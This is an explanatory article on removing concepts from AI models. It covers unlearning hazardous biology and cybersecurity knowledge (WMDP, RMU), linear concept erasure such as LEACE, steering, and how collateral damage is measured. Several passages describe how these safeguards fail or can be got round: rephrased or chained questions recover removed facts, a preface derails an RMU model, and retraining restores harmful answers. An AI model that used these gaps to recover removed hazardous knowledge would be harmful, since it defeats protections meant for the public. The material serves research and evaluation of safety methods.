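# Why removing one concept from an AI model damages its useful output

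## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Concept removal is the attempt to take one concept out of a trained AI model while leaving the model's other abilities unchanged. The target concept may be a body of dangerous knowledge, a bias, an artist's style or a habit of behaviour. For example, a firm that screens job applications may not want its software to weigh an applicant's gender, and a laboratory that releases a language model may not want it to help users make pathogens. Removing the target tends to remove useful abilities too. This loss, called collateral damage, is usually greatest among the target's neighbours, the wanted concepts closest to it in meaning or in the way the model represents them.

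In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a language model that could not help with synthesising anthrax but could still explain how to culture yeast. They wrote multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge, then retrained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to fail them. Its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam across many academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but not of introductory virology, which the researchers had not meant to remove. They concluded that the method "unlearns too much".

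### What a model stores, and where

A language model is a stack of layers that do arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for a particular input. If a student asks why the flu vaccine changes every year, the model uses the same weights it uses for every other question to compute new activations.

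Nobody labels the entries of these vectors, so it is not obvious which parts represent virology. The usual working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a property of the input that a network represents a feature, and treats each feature as having its own direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends in that direction, and when several properties are present, their contributions add up. The best-known evidence comes from older models that turn single words into vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". Some concepts may be exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which the days of the week seem to form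 a circle, which no single direction captures.

A model may need many more features than a layer has numbers. It can still store them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, so that every activation is a point on a sheet of paper. Two features can have perpendicular directions on the sheet, but a third cannot be perpendicular to both. Shi and colleagues work through what happens when three features share the sheet, with their directions 120 degrees apart.

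The three features in this example are virology, immunology and botany. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. When only virology is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, because their directions point partly backwards along virology's. A common operation in neural networks then replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings become 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' original strengths, so the layer has held three features in a two-dimensional space.

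The arrangement depends on the features rarely occurring together. A passage on how antibodies recognise a virus might have virology and immunology both at strength 1, and each would then read as only ½. If botany is also present at strength 1, the three arrows cancel, and the activation is identical to that of a passage about none of them. Researchers call this cross-talk interference. It may also partly explain why removal can do harm, since erasing everything along virology's direction leaves immunology, when it occurs alone, with three-quarters of its former reading.

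Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such layouts through training alone. One of their networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were present in most inputs, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wide layers have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warned, however, that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

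In a real network, researchers first have to find the directions. A widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It expands the activation into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises large strengths, which drives most strengths to zero. Developers can then name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

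In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder learned a dictionary of about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or smaller piece of text). Near an entry for immunology, they found entries for weakened immune systems, for particular diseases such as flu, and for vaccines. This closeness would make it hard to remove only virology from a biology tutor.

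The dictionary is an incomplete estimate of what the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. Shi and colleagues describe a different fault, in which the entry for a general concept fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific entry activates instead. Deleting an entry labelled "virology" could therefore leave some virology in the model. Not all researchers agree that a separate dictionary is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a network's individual neurons, which are the components of certain activation vectors, provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does.

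### Three places to intervene

Methods for removing a concept fall into three families, according to what they change.

Concept erasure changes a model's activations, its internal representation of an input, so that nobody can read the concept from them. In the biology tutor's case, nobody could tell from the changed activations whether a passage dealt with dangerous virology.

Unlearning changes a model's weights by training it further on a forget set (examples of what to remove) and usually a retain set (examples of what to keep). Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

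Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It typically adds or subtracts a multiple of one direction. The tutor's developer would look for a direction that represents dangerous virology and subtract it whenever a student asks a question, and could turn the intervention off later.

Collateral damage occurs in all three. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three language models and found that steering one behaviour commonly changed many others. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A might strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as a developer increases the steering strength. In the experiments in *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning harmed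 retained examples more the closer their activations were to those of the forget set.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a function that outputs random vectors erases any concept perfectly. Such a function also destroys all other information, so the hard part of removing a concept is preserving everything else.

### Three causes of collateral damage

When the tutor loses its introductory virology, the cause may be the subject matter, the way this particular model stores it, or an imprecise removal tool. Writers on the topic often conflate these causes. For instance, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) calls concepts entangled "due to data correlation and superposition", using one word for both a fact about the world's data and a fact about the network. Separating the two is useful because they call for different remedies.

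Statistical dependence between the target concept and the wanted output means that knowing the concept helps predict the output. This dependence is in the data, whatever model is used. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes each input as generated from two factors, the concept to erase and everything worth keeping. If the two are independent, a developer can in principle erase the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly. If they are dependent, the developer cannot do both, because part of what is worth keeping reveals the concept.

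*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* turns this into a ceiling. Write X for the original representation, A for the concept and Z for the erased version. If Z carries no information about A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

If a vector Z carries no information about the concept A, it can only help to tell apart inputs that share the same value of A. The information Z carries about the input X therefore can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. For the same reason, Z can carry at most H(Y|A) of information about any label Y that we want to keep.

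Suppose half of all passages belong in the tutor's lesson on infectious disease, half touch on the forbidden virology, and the two labels agree nine times in ten. The lesson label carries one bit of information, and at most 0.47 of that bit can survive perfect erasure of the virology label, whatever the method. This limit falls gradually from the whole bit when the labels are unrelated to zero when they always agree. Simai and colleagues also saw a gradual effect when they varied the dependence in a simulation, with small departures from independence causing correspondingly small losses.

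This limit applies under a strict standard, where nothing about the concept remains readable. Unlearning often has a weaker goal. For example, a model might keep all the information that marks a passage as being about viruses and lose only the ability to write out a laboratory protocol. But useful output can still depend on the knowledge being removed. Explaining why flu vaccines change each year requires some account of how the virus mutates. If the developer has chosen viral mutation for removal, no algorithm can fully remove it and keep that explanation. The developer can only narrow the target or accept partial removal.

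Entanglement means that, inside the model, the concept being removed shares representations, processing pathways or weights with the concepts we want to keep. Superposition is one way this happens, and shared weights are another. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, the weights that encode the unwanted information also support unrelated abilities, so stronger updates risk making the model less useful in general.

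A model trained differently might store a concept more separately from others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether such separation reduces the damage from removing the concept. The researchers trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the concept to remove. They confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small reserved group of weights, and varied the share of training in which they did this from none to all. They then ran three standard unlearning algorithms on every model. At the same level of forgetting, two of the algorithms did about a quarter as much damage to the retained subjects in the models with the most separated biology as in the ordinary model. With the third, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3, which was within the range of error.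 The researchers acknowledge that the altered training may have changed more than entanglement, but the data and algorithms were the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference.

Imprecision is a fault of the removal method, which disturbs more of the model than it needs to. The evidence comes from comparing methods at a similar strength of removal. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked several models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge which pigment makes plants green. A model treated with RMU, a method that Li and colleagues also devised, answered "chlorophyll". When the researchers added a harmless preface about biosecurity before the question, the model produced gibberish. RMU pushes the activations for dangerous text towards random directions, and Ling and colleagues argue that the preface sends the harmless question into the same unusable region.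 Their own method moves the activations for dangerous text towards nearby ones that belong to ordinary text, and the resulting model answered correctly with or without the preface.

The gap extends beyond one question. On plain MMLU, the two treated models scored almost the same, 56.4% for RMU and 56.6% for the newer method. When a hazardous question was placed before each item, the RMU model's score fell to 29.4%, barely above guessing, and the other model's fell to 43.0%. Some of the damage RMU did was therefore avoidable. It is not known whether a still better method would prevent the rest.

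These causes can also be hard to tell apart from a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes an image classifier that had to forget the class "aquarium fish". Several established methods also damaged its recognition of the four other classes in the fish group, which the paper attributes to strong entanglement. Yet on the same task, a new algorithm reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to zero and kept it high on the rest. The entanglement may well have been real, but a crude method can do damage in an entangled model that a more precise one avoids.

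The biology tutor's developer needs to know what caused the loss before choosing a remedy. If the cause is statistical dependence, better engineering cannot remove the loss. If it is entanglement, training the model differently might, but the model already exists and training another may be expensive. If it is imprecision, the developer needs a better removal method, which is the least expensive remedy. For the lost virology knowledge, Li and colleagues suspected the retain set, because the algorithm could not determine from general Wikipedia text exactly which knowledge to keep. That points to imprecision, but one such result cannot rule out the other explanations.

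Wybitul and colleagues name three ingredients of any unlearning experiment: the model, the data and the algorithm. Researchers can separate the causes of damage by changing one ingredient and holding the other two fixed. But if every known method fails on every available model, the loss might be unavoidable, or the right method might not exist yet. Only a proof about the data can settle which is true. How much of the damage from removing a concept can be avoided, and how?

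## Deciding what must go, what must stay and how to score both

Before choosing a removal method, a developer has to specify what the model should lose and what it should keep, usually by collecting examples of each. For the biology tutor, the forget set might contain papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set might contain lessons on vaccination. The unlearning algorithm has no other description of the boundary, so whether the model keeps knowledge that appears in neither set is largely a matter of luck.

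The forget set also has to match what the model knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared several ways of building a forget set for models that had learned facts about invented authors. The worse a set matched those facts, the more damage unlearning did to other knowledge.

Particular training examples, such as one person's records, are the easiest targets to specify, according to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025). General knowledge is harder because many documents teach it. The hardest targets are capabilities, which arise when a model combines several pieces of knowledge, and knowledge whose danger depends on the context. The researchers expect developers to repeatedly redefine what must be removed as they discover new forms of a harmful capability.

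### Whether the harmful part can be separated

For some capabilities, it may be impossible to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. A programmer who writes secure code has to know how attackers exploit insecure code, and a doctor who diagnoses poisoning has to know what poisons do to the body. A model doing either job needs the same knowledge, which an attacker could also use. Where this dual-use argument against removing capabilities holds, no better algorithm can prevent the loss of useful output. Barez and colleagues add that removal also carries a safety risk, because a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in its own code.

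A model may also infer a fact that has been removed. Suppose a developer removes the fact that a certain teacher works in Lyon. The model still has the name of her school and the school's location, so it can work out the answer. The developer could remove the school's location too, but other users need it. Weakening the model's ability to draw conclusions would ruin it for almost everything. Blocking only this one inference would avoid both losses, but a network would be learning an odd exception, and a rephrased question might get round it. The benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) covers six such routes to a removed fact, including chains of facts, alternative names and the elimination of every other answer. The problem probably gets worse as models get better at reasoning.

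The argument is stronger for broad skills than for details. A doctor needs to recognise nerve-agent poisoning and know the antidote, but does not need to know how to make the agent. Some details are useful almost only for causing harm, and a developer who can list them has a much easier target to remove than "chemistry".

Defenders of unlearning can also point to rare facts, private data and narrow topics, because little else depends on them. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target is identifiable data points rather than a broad capability. The example of the teacher in Lyon shows that even private facts can be connected to other knowledge, but most have few such connections.

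In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tested whether a model could forget one fact about a person and keep a closely related one. They trained a small language model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep their majors. RMU and their own method, PINT, both brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT.

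Shkabrii and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method constrains the activations. RMU pushes all the activations for the forget set towards one point, so the model can no longer distinguish between the people. PINT only reduces how much the activations reveal about the words to be forgotten, and lets them differ in other ways. The damage RMU did here was therefore avoidable, even though both facts concerned the same person. The case was easy in one respect, because none of the model's other knowledge depended on where an invented person worked.

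### Keeping legitimate uses of a dangerous concept

Many real requests are harder than this, because the same concept has good and bad uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) introduced a benchmark for such cases, with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity, encryption and disinformation. One pair matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about protecting user data on a network. A successful method would stop the model from helping with the first and leave it able to answer the second.

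Kale and Harris first trained four open models on both halves of the benchmark, so that each had harmful answers for unlearning to remove. They then applied four unlearning methods and used another language model to grade the answers from 0 to 1. The main score, contextual separation, is average helpfulness on the harmless questions minus average harmfulness on the harmful ones.

The results show why a benchmark has to measure both harmfulness and helpfulness. On the smallest model, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less likely, cut harmfulness from 0.65 to 0.07 but also cut helpfulness from 0.52 to 0.08. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, RMU achieved the best separation of the four methods, at 0.31. A copy of the model trained on only the harmless half reached 0.62, and one trained on the harmless half plus refusals of the harmful requests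 reached 0.43.

These reference models show that a network of this size can help with the harmless questions and still avoid the harmful ones, so the concepts themselves did not make the low scores unavoidable. Although the reference models separate the two behaviours, they may still contain the knowledge needed to write the script.

There are other reasons for caution. Kale and Harris ran the unlearning methods with shared settings that they had not tuned, so the ranking of the methods is unreliable. The older GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method might separate them partly by style. The benchmark also leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for most methods on one model, but among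 the three worst for every method on another.

In a follow-up, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) trained four newer models to lose hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, while confining the weight changes to directions that harmless questions hardly use. After training, Qwen3.5-4B complied with every harmless ConceptGuard question in the test set, and its compliance with the harmful ones fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse while keeping the knowledge. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same method reduced hazardous accuracy more, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

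The developer must decide whether the target is a behaviour or the knowledge behind it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes unlearning as removing a concept regardless of context, so it poorly suits knowledge that is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

### Test questions near the target and far from it

Measuring the result requires at least three sets of test questions, one on the target, one on its neighbours and one on unrelated subjects. For image generators, the neighbour tests use pictures of similar objects or styles. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used these three kinds of test to trace how damage spreads. They built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages in ten subject areas and ran unlearning separately on each. Their main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly.

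With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget sets, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same subject area and 2.4-fold on passages from other areas. The order was the same for both models and all three algorithms the researchers tried. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B only, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 on the same subject area and 2.9 on other areas. The drop was almost as large in other areas as in the same area, perhaps because this version of gradient ascent used no retain set.

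Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning. The most useful predictors were comparisons between the forget set and the test set, such as how similar their subjects were. A developer could use such predictions to decide which neighbours to test.

Many studies don't test concepts related to the removed one and report only the average score on a broad benchmark such as MMLU. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally and accuracy in one fell from 60% to 25%, the average would fall by only 0.6 points, which a reader would probably take for noise.

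*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a model trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology. The researchers took keywords from the biology papers in the forget set, generated harmless questions about them, and discarded any that could be answered from the forget set, which left 105. The model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4% after unlearning, but its average grade on these questions fell from 7.85 to 4.50 out of 10, and 46% of its answers to them received the lowest possible grade. It could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

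Ko and colleagues then trained a second model to search for questions that the first one would fail, including questions on subjects far from the target. On the resulting set, 98.7% of answers received the lowest grade. That figure is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the second model was trained to find them, but it does show that they occur on questions a fixed test would not cover.

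Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage to a model treated with a different unlearning method by retraining it on the questions it had failed. One version of the retraining raised the grade on neighbouring questions from 3.45 to 7.23, almost its original level. But the share of harmful answers, which unlearning had reduced to zero, rose to 90%. The retraining had undone most of the removal, so the good score on neighbouring questions meant very little.

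### Comparing methods at equal removal

Removal and damage usually grow together as a developer turns up a method's strength, so a method can look gentle simply because it has removed less. A fair comparison tries many settings of each method and records, for each strength of removal, the least damage that any setting achieved:

D(r) = the smallest collateral damage among settings that remove at least r.

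The curve of D(r) is the erasure-damage frontier. In an invented example, a model starts with 65% accuracy on hazardous questions, where guessing would give 25%, and 70% on neighbouring questions. A developer tries methods A and B at their default settings, then adjusts each to match how much the other removed.

| Method and setting (invented figures) | Hazardous accuracy | Neighbour accuracy | Neighbour loss |
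|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 45% | 66% | 4 points |
| B, default | 29% | 60% | 10 points |
| A, stronger | 29% | 52% | 18 points |
| B, weaker | 45% | 68% | 2 points |

B is better than A when both reduce hazardous accuracy to the same level. At 29%, A lowers useful accuracy by 18 points and B by 10. At 45%, A lowers it by 4 points and B by 2. A seems better at the default settings, where it lowers useful accuracy by 4 points and B by 10, because it leaves half of the removable hazardous accuracy in place.

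Dividing the damage by the removal would not have revealed this. At the default settings, A loses 0.20 neighbour points for each hazardous point removed and B loses 0.28, so A still appears better. Gentle settings get better ratios because damage in this example grows faster than removal. Su and colleagues use a similar ratio, with changes in log perplexity instead of accuracy. It works well for comparing forget sets under one algorithm, but it could mislead when comparing algorithms of different strengths.

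Shkabrii and colleagues compared whole frontiers by running PINT and six other methods at about 2,400 settings across eight tests. They summarised each frontier by the area under it, where 1 means reaching the removal target with no loss. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. But frontiers can cross even when one method has a higher average, and then the best method depends on how much removal the developer needs.

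*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes an easier way to match methods. The researcher mixes the weights from before and after unlearning, choosing the proportion for each method so that all of them reach the same score on retained knowledge. With the damage held equal, the researcher then compares how much each method has removed. *GRU* (2025) makes this comparison at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original retained performance.

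Matching also requires a sensible target score, which on a multiple-choice test is the score expected from guessing. A score near zero suggests that the model is avoiding the right answer or producing nonsense, and the additional damage done to reach it doesn't make the model forget more. For facts learned from particular documents, the usual target is the score of a model trained without those documents. A model that reaches the correct target may still retain the knowledge, because the score measures only its answers.

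A measured frontier can prove that a certain level of damage is avoidable, but it includes only the methods and settings that somebody has tried.

### How a shared setting can pick the winner

In October 2026, Chew, Lu and colleagues showed in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. They tried to make models that take both images and text forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Benchmarks in this area often run every method with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights during training.

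The researchers compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent designed to keep the model's answers on the retain set unchanged. They scored each method by its average result on retained concepts minus its average on forgotten ones. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min scored much higher. A benchmark that used the same learning rate for both methods could have ranked either one first, depending on the rate.

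When Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine methods separately, two of the oldest and simplest ranked highest, but none performed well. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top-ranked method reduced accuracy in classifying images of forgotten concepts from 74.9% to 4.3%, but it also reduced accuracy on retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. The ranking gives equal weight to each point of forgetting and retention, so a developer who could not accept a 24-point loss on retained concepts would rank the methods differently.

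Chew and colleagues identify two further faults in existing benchmarks. The first is testing a method on the examples it trained on. A model may fail to recognise the photographs of Tokyo Tower in the forget set but still recognise the tower from another angle, so they used separate images for training and testing. The second is not testing each concept both with and without a picture. When they did both, Qwen3-VL-8B after RMU correctly answered 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions that came with an image of a forgotten concept, but 83.9% of those that named the concept in text.

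The other fault is testing on knowledge that researchers have only just added. Many benchmarks teach a model invented facts through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and then test whether a method can remove them. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added this way. With one widely used algorithm, performance on the invented concepts dropped sharply within the first pass through the training data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly.

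### A positive cost, under assumptions

Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the two kinds of knowledge differ. Let θ₀ be the model's weights after its original training. For a model with weights θ, T(θ) measures its knowledge of the target, and H(θ) measures its knowledge of the concepts it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when T(θ) is at or below a threshold τ, and the damage is the drop in H from the original model, H(θ₀) − H(θ).

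If fine-tuning added the target knowledge, the developer can return to θ₀, the model before fine-tuning. That model lacks the target knowledge, so forgetting succeeds and the damage to useful output is zero. This part of the proposition needs no special assumptions, but it measures damage against θ₀. Returning to θ₀ would also erase anything useful that fine-tuning added, such as the majors in the experiment on occupations and majors.

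Knowledge from the original training is different, because θ₀ already contains it. Let γ = T(θ₀) − τ be the amount of forgetting required. The proof makes three assumptions about weights near θ₀:

1. T changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move. To forget enough, the weights must therefore move at least γ/K.
2. The slope of H at θ₀ is at most ε₀ in any direction. The original model is close to its best on the retained concepts, so a small change can improve them only slightly.
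3. Moving the weights a distance d in any direction leaves H at least μd²/2 below what its slope at θ₀ would predict, where μ is positive.

The proof also requires ε₀ < μγ/(2K), so that the penalty in the third assumption outweighs any improvement allowed by the second. The cost of forgetting then satisfies

H(θ₀) − H(θ) ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0.

With the invented values γ = 0.4, K = 2, μ = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move at least 0.2. The penalty is then at least 0.2 and the possible improvement at most 0.02, so H falls by at least 0.18. Doubling the required forgetting would quadruple the minimum penalty.

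The proposition depends almost entirely on its third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. It says that every change to the weights carries a penalty for the retained concepts, and that this penalty outgrows any initial improvement once the weights move far enough. That is close to assuming the entanglement that the proposition is meant to explain. A model with billions of weights might have some direction of change that lowers T and barely affects H. If it does, the third assumption fails and the bound no longer applies.

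## Erasing an attribute from a model's internal representation

Many organisations use a model only to turn text or images into vectors, which smaller programs use as input. A firm that screens job applications might store one vector per application and train a classifier on them to predict each applicant's profession. To keep gender out of the predictions, the firm can change the vectors without changing the model. It uses a sample of vectors from applicants whose gender is known to fit an eraser, a function that alters a vector. It can then apply the eraser to every new vector without knowing the applicant's gender.

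The damage depends on which kinds of classifier must be unable to recover the erased attribute. A linear classifier only multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A small neural network can detect more complicated patterns, so preventing it from recovering gender usually requires changing the vectors more.

### Linear erasure and LEACE

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word vectors by deleting a single direction. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that classifiers could still recover gender from the altered vectors. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then removes from every vector the component that the classifier uses. The resulting vectors lie in the classifier's null space, so it gives them all the same score. A new classifier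 may still find gender along another direction, so INLP repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Each round also deletes any other information the vectors stored along the removed direction.

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), replaced the loop with a single formula. In one of the paper's comparisons, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

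LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit the eraser, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This applies to any convex loss function, including those usually used to train classifiers. The guarantee holds exactly when the groups, such as women and men, have the same mean vector. A linear score's average over a group equals its value at the group's mean, so groups with the same mean vector have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing the varying scores with that shared average never raises the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

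Many erasers could equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values the formula is

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Here x is the original vector, μ is the mean of all the vectors, and δ is the difference between the two groups' means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The fraction is a single number that estimates how far x leans towards one group. LEACE multiplies δ by this number and subtracts the result from x.

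The Σ⁻¹ comes from a step called whitening. LEACE first rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, then deletes the concept's direction with an ordinary perpendicular projection, and then undoes the rescaling. Without whitening, the eraser would not separate the concept from anything else that varies strongly along δ.

In an invented example, each applicant's vector has two numbers. Being a woman adds 1 to both numbers, and being a man subtracts 1 from both. Being senior adds 4 to the first number, and being junior subtracts 4 from it. The four kinds of applicant are equally common.

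| Applicant | Original vector | Perpendicular projection without whitening | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior woman | (5, 1) | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Senior man | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (4, 0) |
| Junior woman | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−4, 0) |
| Junior man | (−5, −1) | (−2, 2) | (−4, 0) |

Both erasers hide gender. The plain projection estimates gender from the average of the two numbers, which seniority also affects. It therefore halves the seniority signal in the first number and adds the other half, with its sign reversed, to the second. LEACE estimates gender from the second number alone, because seniority does not affect it, and leaves seniority at its full strength of 4. The average squared change is 10 for the plain projection and 2 for LEACE.

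The damage can be just as small in practice. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from vectors that the language model BERT had computed for short biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the subject's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Why the smallest change can still harm another task

LEACE minimises the distance the vectors move, but distance is a poor measure of usefulness, because a small movement may remove the only trace of a disease and a large one may not affect any information that is used. If a wanted feature lies along the same axis as the target, LEACE can delete it even when the two are unrelated in the data. When they are related, equalising the means also removes some information about the wanted feature.

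In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from erasing an attribute, using 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital sharing vectors so that others could detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without learning which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

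AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731.

Most of the loss comes from making the group averages equal. Suppose a linear score is one unit higher for images with a pneumothorax and ignores tubes. Its average would be 0.77 units higher in the tube group because pneumothorax is much more common there. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so the score has to fall by 0.77 units for images with a tube. An image of a treated pneumothorax, which shows both the condition and a tube, then scores only 0.23 units above an image with neither. He and colleagues found that treated cases were harder to detect than untreated ones after erasure, and that 73%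 of the total loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without.

A small neural network's score fell far less, from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors, but in a form a linear classifier could not use.

SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE, is designed to protect a chosen task, in this case diagnosis. It equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the diagnosis. But after He and colleagues retrained the linear classifiers, its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, because both erasers delete the same direction.

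He and colleagues had more success when they changed the requirement to equalise the means of the tube and no-tube groups separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among patients without one. With this variant, TC-LEACE, the linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect tubes about equally well after either eraser, with an AUROC of 0.767 for TC-LEACE and 0.771 for LEACE. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis did better after TC-LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.804 after LEACE, because the diagnosis was now easy to infer from the vectors and a pneumothorax makes a tube more likely.

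So the hospital could avoid most of the loss only by accepting that inference. Accepting it seems reasonable when the recipients are entitled to the diagnosis anyway. An employer who wants profession predictions unrelated to gender could not accept the equivalent inference.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using four vision models. Losses were larger when the two attributes were more strongly associated. A formula using only measurements taken before erasure explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the main part of the linear classifier's loss, so a developer can estimate much of the damage before erasing an attribute.

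TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse in the weakest third. Across all pairs, its advantage did not pass the test the researchers set in advance, so the method is mainly useful where the association is strong.

### When erasure improves the useful output

Sometimes the attribute being erased is the source of error. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian et al., 2025) describes a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by topic. Clustering software groups texts with similar vectors, and here it tends to put tweets and bill summaries in separate clusters. The vectors represent the type of document as well as its topic, and type can affect the distances between them more than topic does.

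Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about a document's source or language from the vectors that ten models produce from text. In one test, they pooled congressional bills with newspaper articles, sorted them into 21 clusters and measured purity, the extent to which a cluster contains a single topic. Removal increased purity for all ten models, in one case from 0.380 to 0.549. Some other combinations gained almost nothing, with one model's purity going from 0.289 to 0.290 on executive orders and newspaper articles.

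The largest gains came in searches across languages. In one multilingual test, the share of documents whose nearest match was the correct counterpart rose from 18% to 83%. The data included summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Before erasure, the vectors for the German and French summaries varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost perfectly, so a search starting from a German summary would favour other German summaries over the French summary of the same case.

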